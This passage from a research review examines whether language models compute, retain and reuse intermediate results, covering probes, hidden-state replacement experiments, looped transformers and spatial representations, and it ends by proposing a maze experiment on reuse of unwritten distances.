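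The instructions make it fairly likely that the models used their notes. For short answers, Lin and colleagues told the models "Do not recompute anything that already exists" in the notes. For the longest answers, they told the models to recompute and double-check any numbers first. Li and colleagues' maze prompt allowed reuse of earlier work but did not require it. Putting a false inference into the notes would show how closely the models followed these instructions.

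Sharing the notes across ten questions about the same text cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that a token written while a user waits costs ten times as much as one written in advance. For example, if preparation takes 10,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 500 tokens to 100, the cost per question over ten questions falls from 5,000 units to 2,000, also a factor of 2.5. If all tokens cost the same, it rises from 500 to 1,100. Preparation would lower the total cost from the third question onward in the first case, but only from the 26th in the second.

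Reusing an inference also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose ten questions depend on the same inference, which the model gets wrong 5% of the time, and nothing else can go wrong. If the model works out the inference afresh for each question, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. If it works out the inference once and reuses it, it gets all ten right 95% of the time and all ten wrong 5% of the time. The average score is the same in both cases, but reuse concentrates the mistakes in fewer sets of questions.

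Concentrated mistakes can be harder to notice because the answers agree with each other. Suppose the model's notes about the game gave the remainders as 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 2. The model would still count 809 winning stacks for Bob and get the original question right, but it would give the wrong answer for 37 tokens. Someone who checked only the first answer would have no reason to doubt the notes. Checking the rule on a few small stacks would reveal the mistake, and would take the same effort however many questions depend on the rule.

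## Intermediate results inside the network

Changing the text of an earlier answer can only test results the model wrote down. A model could answer "True" to a maze question without writing that D is four steps from M, so the experimenter would have no number to change. If the model still represents that distance, it must do so in its hidden states.

Researchers look for intermediate results in two main ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular value from a hidden state, or they can replace a hidden state with one from another input and see whether the output changes accordingly.

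### Probes and state replacement

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used both methods to find out when a model computes its intermediate results. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where B = 5 is a sub-answer and A = 6 is the final answer. After three worked examples, the models wrote a short chain of thought that solved for B and then A, and they were right nearly every time.

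A linear probe gives each possible digit d a score:

score<sub>d</sub> = w<sub>d</sub> · h + b<sub>d</sub>

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w<sub>d</sub> and the constant b<sub>d</sub>. The probe predicts the digit with the highest score. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every position, layer and variable, with 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems.

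Before the chain of thought, the best probe in Qwen2.5-7B identified B 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. During the chain, accuracy rose to 100% for B and 97.4% for A. Eight other models showed the same pattern, with accuracy on B before the chain between 29% and 67%.

In a state replacement experiment, researchers ran the model on two problems with different answers, such as 6 and 7, and copied hidden states from the second run into the first. If the model then answers 7 to the first problem, the copied states influence its answer. Copying states from the chain of thought often changed the answer in this way, while copying states from the problem text had little effect. The researchers concluded that the model works out its results as it writes.

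This conclusion is less secure because the chain repeats "B = 2 + 3" just before it gives B, and the experimenters kept that text unchanged. A model that had already computed the 5 could have added the numbers again from the repeated equation, in which case replacing the earlier states would have no effect.

### When a probe misleads

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network computed the value, because the probe can do some arithmetic itself. Suppose a hidden state contains copies of two numbers, x and y, but not their sum. A probe can give each candidate s the score

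2s(x + y) − s²

When x is 2 and y is 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so 5 scores highest. The correct sum always scores highest, and each score is a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant, so a linear probe can compute it. The problems in this study mixed addition and subtraction, which this method can't fully handle, but it could still raise a probe's accuracy well above chance.

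Some problems included an equation that the model didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5. Before the chain of thought, probes identified the needed sub-answer 47.7% of the time and the unneeded value 43.7% of the time. The model may have been calculating both values, but the probes may also have been picking up the numbers in the two equations.

A failed probe can also mislead. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made ten copies of each word problem, identical except for the last digit of one number. Any difference between the copies in a later hidden state must therefore come from that digit. Shalev Merin subtracted the average of the ten states, which removes what they have in common, and trained a probe on the rest.

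At the last token of the prompt, this probe identified the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models, and at least 92% of the time in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it 12–27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training it on about 45,000 questions raised its best result to 52%, and only in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher using an ordinary probe might have wrongly concluded that the digit was absent.

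The last token also carried information about irrelevant details. When Shalev Merin added a sentence about coloured benches in a nearby park, the ten-copy method identified the colour at that token at least 99% of the time in Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model. If every input leaves a trace at that position, a probe that seems to find a computed result may instead be detecting the inputs.

### Testing for a computed value

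Shalev Merin compares each probe of the network's hidden state with a probe given only copies of the inputs. If the hidden-state probe does better, the network must have combined the inputs in some way.

But a network can mix two numbers without computing anything in particular, and both their sum and their difference may then be readable from its hidden states. The next test therefore swaps addition and subtraction. Maya starts with a stickers, and someone gives her b more in one version of the problem and takes b away in the other. If the network works out how many she has at that point, its hidden states should reflect a + b in the first version and a − b in the second.

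The test measures how much of the variation in the hidden states each value explains, after removing the copies. In Ouro-1.4B, the results at one position were:

| Problem | a + b explains | a − b explains |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Minus | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The value the problem needs leads by 0.2 percentage points on plus problems and 0.7 on minus problems, an average of 0.45. Dividing this average by the needed value's average share, 0.7%, gives about 0.64. Shalev Merin reports 0.63, using unrounded figures. The pass mark is 0.30 because artificial data with mixed inputs but no computed value never scored above 0.19.

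So the intermediate value passed the test, though it explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. However, Maya later uses c stickers, so the answer is a + b − c, and a network that has the answer and a copy of c can get a + b by adding them. The test can't distinguish this from computing a + b as a step toward the answer.

The test of use replaces only the part of the hidden state that varies with the candidate value, excluding directions that carry copies of the inputs, and compares the effect with that of replacing a random part. Shalev Merin applied an earlier version, which didn't exclude the copies, to the sticker problems. The replacement changed the answer's last digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random part. Shalev Merin considers it unresolved whether the network uses the candidate value.

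Shalev Merin also ran the tests on cases where the right result was known. The first version of the plus–minus swap failed, and a new version replaced it. In small networks trained for the purpose, the new version also detected the value at positions where the network didn't use it. Passing the swap is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the test of use shows whether the network uses it.

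### A country the model never writes

The method gave a much clearer result for two-step recall. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Answering requires identifying the country, which the model never writes.

Shalev Merin took the hidden state at the last token of the city's name and replaced the part that encodes the country with the same part from a city in another country. With Lyon and Kraków, for example, the answer should change from Paris to Warsaw. The model gave the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Swapping the whole state produced that answer in 85% of pairs, and swapping a random part almost never did. This is strong evidence that the model identified the country and used it to answer.

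A simple readout at the end of the sentence also identified the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the entire hidden state at that position, at any layer tested up to 20, had no effect. Probing only this position would therefore have found the right fact in a place where the model wasn't using it.

The order in which facts become readable can also be misleading. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four steps. They inserted hidden states into a second prompt and had the model put their content into words. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average. The first intermediate fact became readable later, at layer 5.6, at the name the question starts from. If the model worked strictly one step per stage, the intermediate fact should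 have appeared first. They saw no such reversal on two-step questions.

### Sub-answers before the chain of thought

Shalev Merin applied the same tests to the problems of Kudo and colleagues, again in Qwen2.5-7B. Before the chain of thought, an ordinary probe identified B 64% of the time, somewhat more often than in the original study. The model had combined the operands and not just copied them, but the plus–minus swap didn't clearly show that the combination depended on the operation.

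A shorter chain, which gives B without repeating its equation, avoids the difficulty with the original replacement test. With this chain, replacing the hidden state at the end of B's equation in the problem changed the written value of B in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit changed it just as often, but replacing what encoded B apart from that digit changed it in only 2% of pairs. The model seems to have fetched the digit and done the sum when it needed to write B. Shalev Merin is more cautious and says the tests can't show whether the model has computed B before the chain starts.

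The evidence is better when the model must answer at once. Consider two problems with the same answer:

| Problem | B | A |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2 | 4 | 6 |

If the network computes B and carries it forward to the point where it answers, replacing the states along the way with those from the second problem should change its answer to the first problem to 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either problem.

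Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five positions between B's equation and the token just before the answer, in every layer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.3% of pairs that differed in B's first number and 0.2% of pairs that differed in its second. Replacing the states at the differing number produced that answer in 90% and 88% of pairs, respectively. The network apparently used the original numbers until late, up to about layer 23 of 28, and had no separate value of B on its way to the answer.

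Because both problems have the answer 6, this test can't detect whether a finished answer is also passed along the same route. A further test used pairs with different answers but the same number added to B. Replacing the five positions gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, compared with nearly 100% for the differing number. Most of that effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. There may therefore be a weak early trace of the answer.

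These results are consistent with the view that the sub-answer isn't ready before the model starts to write, at least for this model and single-digit sums. But the original probes were poor evidence for that view. When the model answered directly, a probe at the prompt's last token still identified B up to 58% of the time, even though the answer didn't depend on the state there.

The same model therefore used an unwritten intermediate result in one task and apparently used the original numbers again in another. If we find that a model reuses unwritten results about countries, we can't infer much about what it does with distances.

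### Computing, keeping and reusing a result

A network may compute a result and then lose it, or hold it in a form that later steps can't use. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly.

The task was to follow a table of rules. For example, a machine in state A that receives the input 0 might have to move to state B and output 1. The network received the table, the starting state and up to 32 inputs, and had to give the machine's state and output after each input. It ran one round per input, and the answer for the first input appeared in round 1, the second in round 2, and so on.

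To test whether the network used these results, the researchers replaced the hidden state for the eighth input, in round 8, with one from a run in which the machine had reached a different state. If it did, all the later answers should follow from the new state. The answers matched a simulator's continuation exactly for all 24 remaining inputs, in all 237 usable pairs and in each of ten networks. This is very clear evidence of use, because each pair had only one correct continuation.

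Networks trained to give only the last answer, in round 32, were always right in that round but often lost the answer if they kept running. Accuracy fell to 61% after one more round and to 22% by round 64. Training on one randomly chosen position per example, instead of always the last, kept 99.8% of the final answers correct at round 64.

Even those networks couldn't reuse a state as soon as its answer appeared. Zhou and colleagues froze the hidden state at each position in the round when its answer first became readable, and let the other positions continue. Accuracy on the last answer dropped from 100% to 4.1%. In another set of networks that also kept their answers well, it dropped to 6.3%. Freezing each state four rounds later did not reduce accuracy, and a two-round delay was enough for the first set.

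The frozen answers were correct, and they stayed correct when the researchers stored each one outside the network at the same moment. Errors began when other positions had to work from the frozen states. The third position failed first because it relied on the first position's state, which had missed one update. The experiments don't show whether that update would have added information about the result or only about timing, such as how far the computation had got.

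A network that another group had trained to solve mazes behaved the same way. It solved all 32 test mazes and kept them solved for as long as the researchers ran it. When they froze each pixel as soon as its answer settled, the network solved none. When they waited two more rounds before freezing each pixel, it solved 28, and when they waited four, it solved all 32.

These networks are only indirect evidence about large language models. The repeated block in the main ones has about 400,000 parameters, compared with billions in the language models discussed here. The researchers trained these networks from scratch on a single artificial task, with correct intermediate states as part of the training signal. The networks also couldn't write out a result and read it back, which is the easiest way for a language model to keep one.

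An ordinary language model also differs in design. Each token passes through each layer once, and its hidden states then stay fixed while the model processes later tokens, so there are no extra rounds in which an earlier state could become usable. Depth could still cause a similar problem. If a distance appears only in a late layer, later tokens can use it only in the layers after that, which may be too few for another step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly repeats some of its layers, but nobody has shown that results inside it become reusable only after a delay.

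### Directions for left, right and above

If language models hold positions in their hidden states, they may hold them in a form that is easy to combine. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for such a form in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and averaged the hidden states for each relation.

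They then added the average for "above" to the average for "right" and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and to the right". In a space reduced to a few dimensions, the sum and the diagonal average pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. In the full space, the cosine was only 0.39 (an angle of 67 degrees), so about 15% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. The spatial part of the hidden states is nearly additive, but most of what they contain is not spatial.

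To test whether the model used these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the hidden state just before the model output an object's position. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases. It always matched for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". Because they made the change right before the answer, it may have made a word such as "above" more likely without affecting how the model represented the object's position. A stronger test would use a question whose answer follows from the new position but uses a different word.

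An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, asked more directly whether such codes drive answers. Their tasks involved combining relations between objects, tracking which way someone faces, and following a series of moves. The models had to answer immediately.

Probes recovered positions best from the middle or later layers of Qwen2.5-7B, where they explained 37% of the variation in relative positions and about 40% in the moving object's coordinates. They did much worse in the final layers. When the researchers replaced hidden states in layers 14 to 18 with those for a different position, the outputs shifted towards that position. Removing the features most closely related to space lowered accuracy on the movement task by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

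Results on the direction-facing task are harder to interpret. Removing spatial features reportedly lowered accuracy by 29%, but Qwen2.5-7B was right only 23–28% of the time before the removal, which the study describes as near chance. Probes also found almost no trace of the direction in the hidden states. The model may have no mechanism for working out direction, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about how it does the task.

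Probes can recover positions even from a model that rarely answers correctly. On the English relation questions, they explained 38% of the variation in positions in Llama 3 8B, about as much as in Qwen, but Llama answered only 4% of the questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 49%. Llama probably scored so low because it often failed to answer in the required format, so its positions may still have been adequate.

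Only 12–18% of the spatial features were shared between tasks. A model might therefore represent a position while following moves but be unable to use that representation to answer a question about spatial relations. In a maze, finding a route and comparing two distances may use different features.

Studies of images suggest that the timing and wording of a question also affect whether a model uses such a code. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* found that changing the spatial code at an object's name could alter answers about left and right. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, made similar changes in ten vision-language models that were asked which quarter of an image contained an object. The changes had almost no effect in the first layers, although the code was already present there. In the middle or deeper layers, they moved all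 ten models' answers towards the new position.

When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the effect at the object's name nearly disappeared in eight models. It returned when the prompt told them to describe where they saw the object. However, Wang and Xu measured which answer letter the model favoured as its next token, and a model told to think step by step normally starts with an explanation instead of a letter. When they checked three models at the point where the answer letter came, the change again favoured the new position, so the models may have used the information later.

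### A grid the model learns but doesn't use

The closest parallel to the maze questions is an experiment by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They placed unrelated words on a grid and, without describing the grid, gave models the sequence of words visited on a long walk across it. As the walk went on, the hidden states for neighbouring words became more alike, until distances between hidden states roughly matched distances on the grid.

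The models then had to use the grid. The prompt showed examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and then gave a new word to apply it to. The four open models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, did poorly. Their best results were about 40%, on the smaller grid.

The models could mostly work out the rule. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. The words' hidden states also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than during the walk. The models had built a map from earlier text, but much of it was missing or inaccessible when they had to answer the later question. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, meaning it is readable but does not affect the response. Reasoning models that could write out their steps did better, though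 not reliably.

A maze prompt, by contrast, states the links explicitly, so a model can refer back to them. The model may still have the same difficulty with anything it worked out for an earlier question but didn't write down.

### Measuring hidden states in the maze test

Li and colleagues queried their four models through an online service that returned answers but not hidden states. They acknowledge that their conclusions rest on the models' behaviour and suggest probes and related methods for future work. Repeating the experiment with these methods would require a model whose weights are public.

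Probes would be a sensible start, but simple ones might miss the maze's layout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, linear probes reconstructed the grid around an agent with only 39.1% accuracy, and more flexible probes did better. A probe could also derive a distance from copies of the maze's links in the hidden states, even if the model had not computed that distance itself, so replacing hidden states would be the more important step.

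The earlier question of how many steps farther M is from A than from D would work well here. Its answer for Maze II is 8 − 4 = 4. In a partner maze where D is 6 steps from M and 10 from C, and A's distances stay the same, the answer is 8 − 6 = 2, but both component answers are still "True". If neither maze has loops, both lists contain 24 links, so the two prompts can line up token by token.

An experimenter could take hidden states from the partner maze and insert them into a run on Maze II, either where the model reads the map or where it handles the question about D. The states at the other place would have to stay as they were. The two routes then predict different answers:

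| States from the partner maze | If the model reuses its working | If it starts again from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Question about D and its answer | 2 | 4 |
| Map | 4 | 2 |

This would test whether a model reuses a distance that never appears in the text, which neither the models' explanations nor their accuracy can reveal. The states at the question about D may also contain parts of the map, so the experiment would need a control, such as replacing them with states from another partner maze that has different links but the same distances. The answer should then stay at 4. If it changes, the model is probably using parts of the wrong map.

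The main obstacle is that the model has to answer correctly without writing the distances down. Without instructions to reason, none of the four models in the path-finding task solved more than 48% of the 5×5 mazes from the list of links, even with worked examples in the prompt. A model that can't measure the distances has nothing to reuse, so the experiment would probably have to start with smaller mazes or a stronger open model. If replacing the states at the question about D then didn't change the answer, that would count against reuse only if replacing the map did change it.
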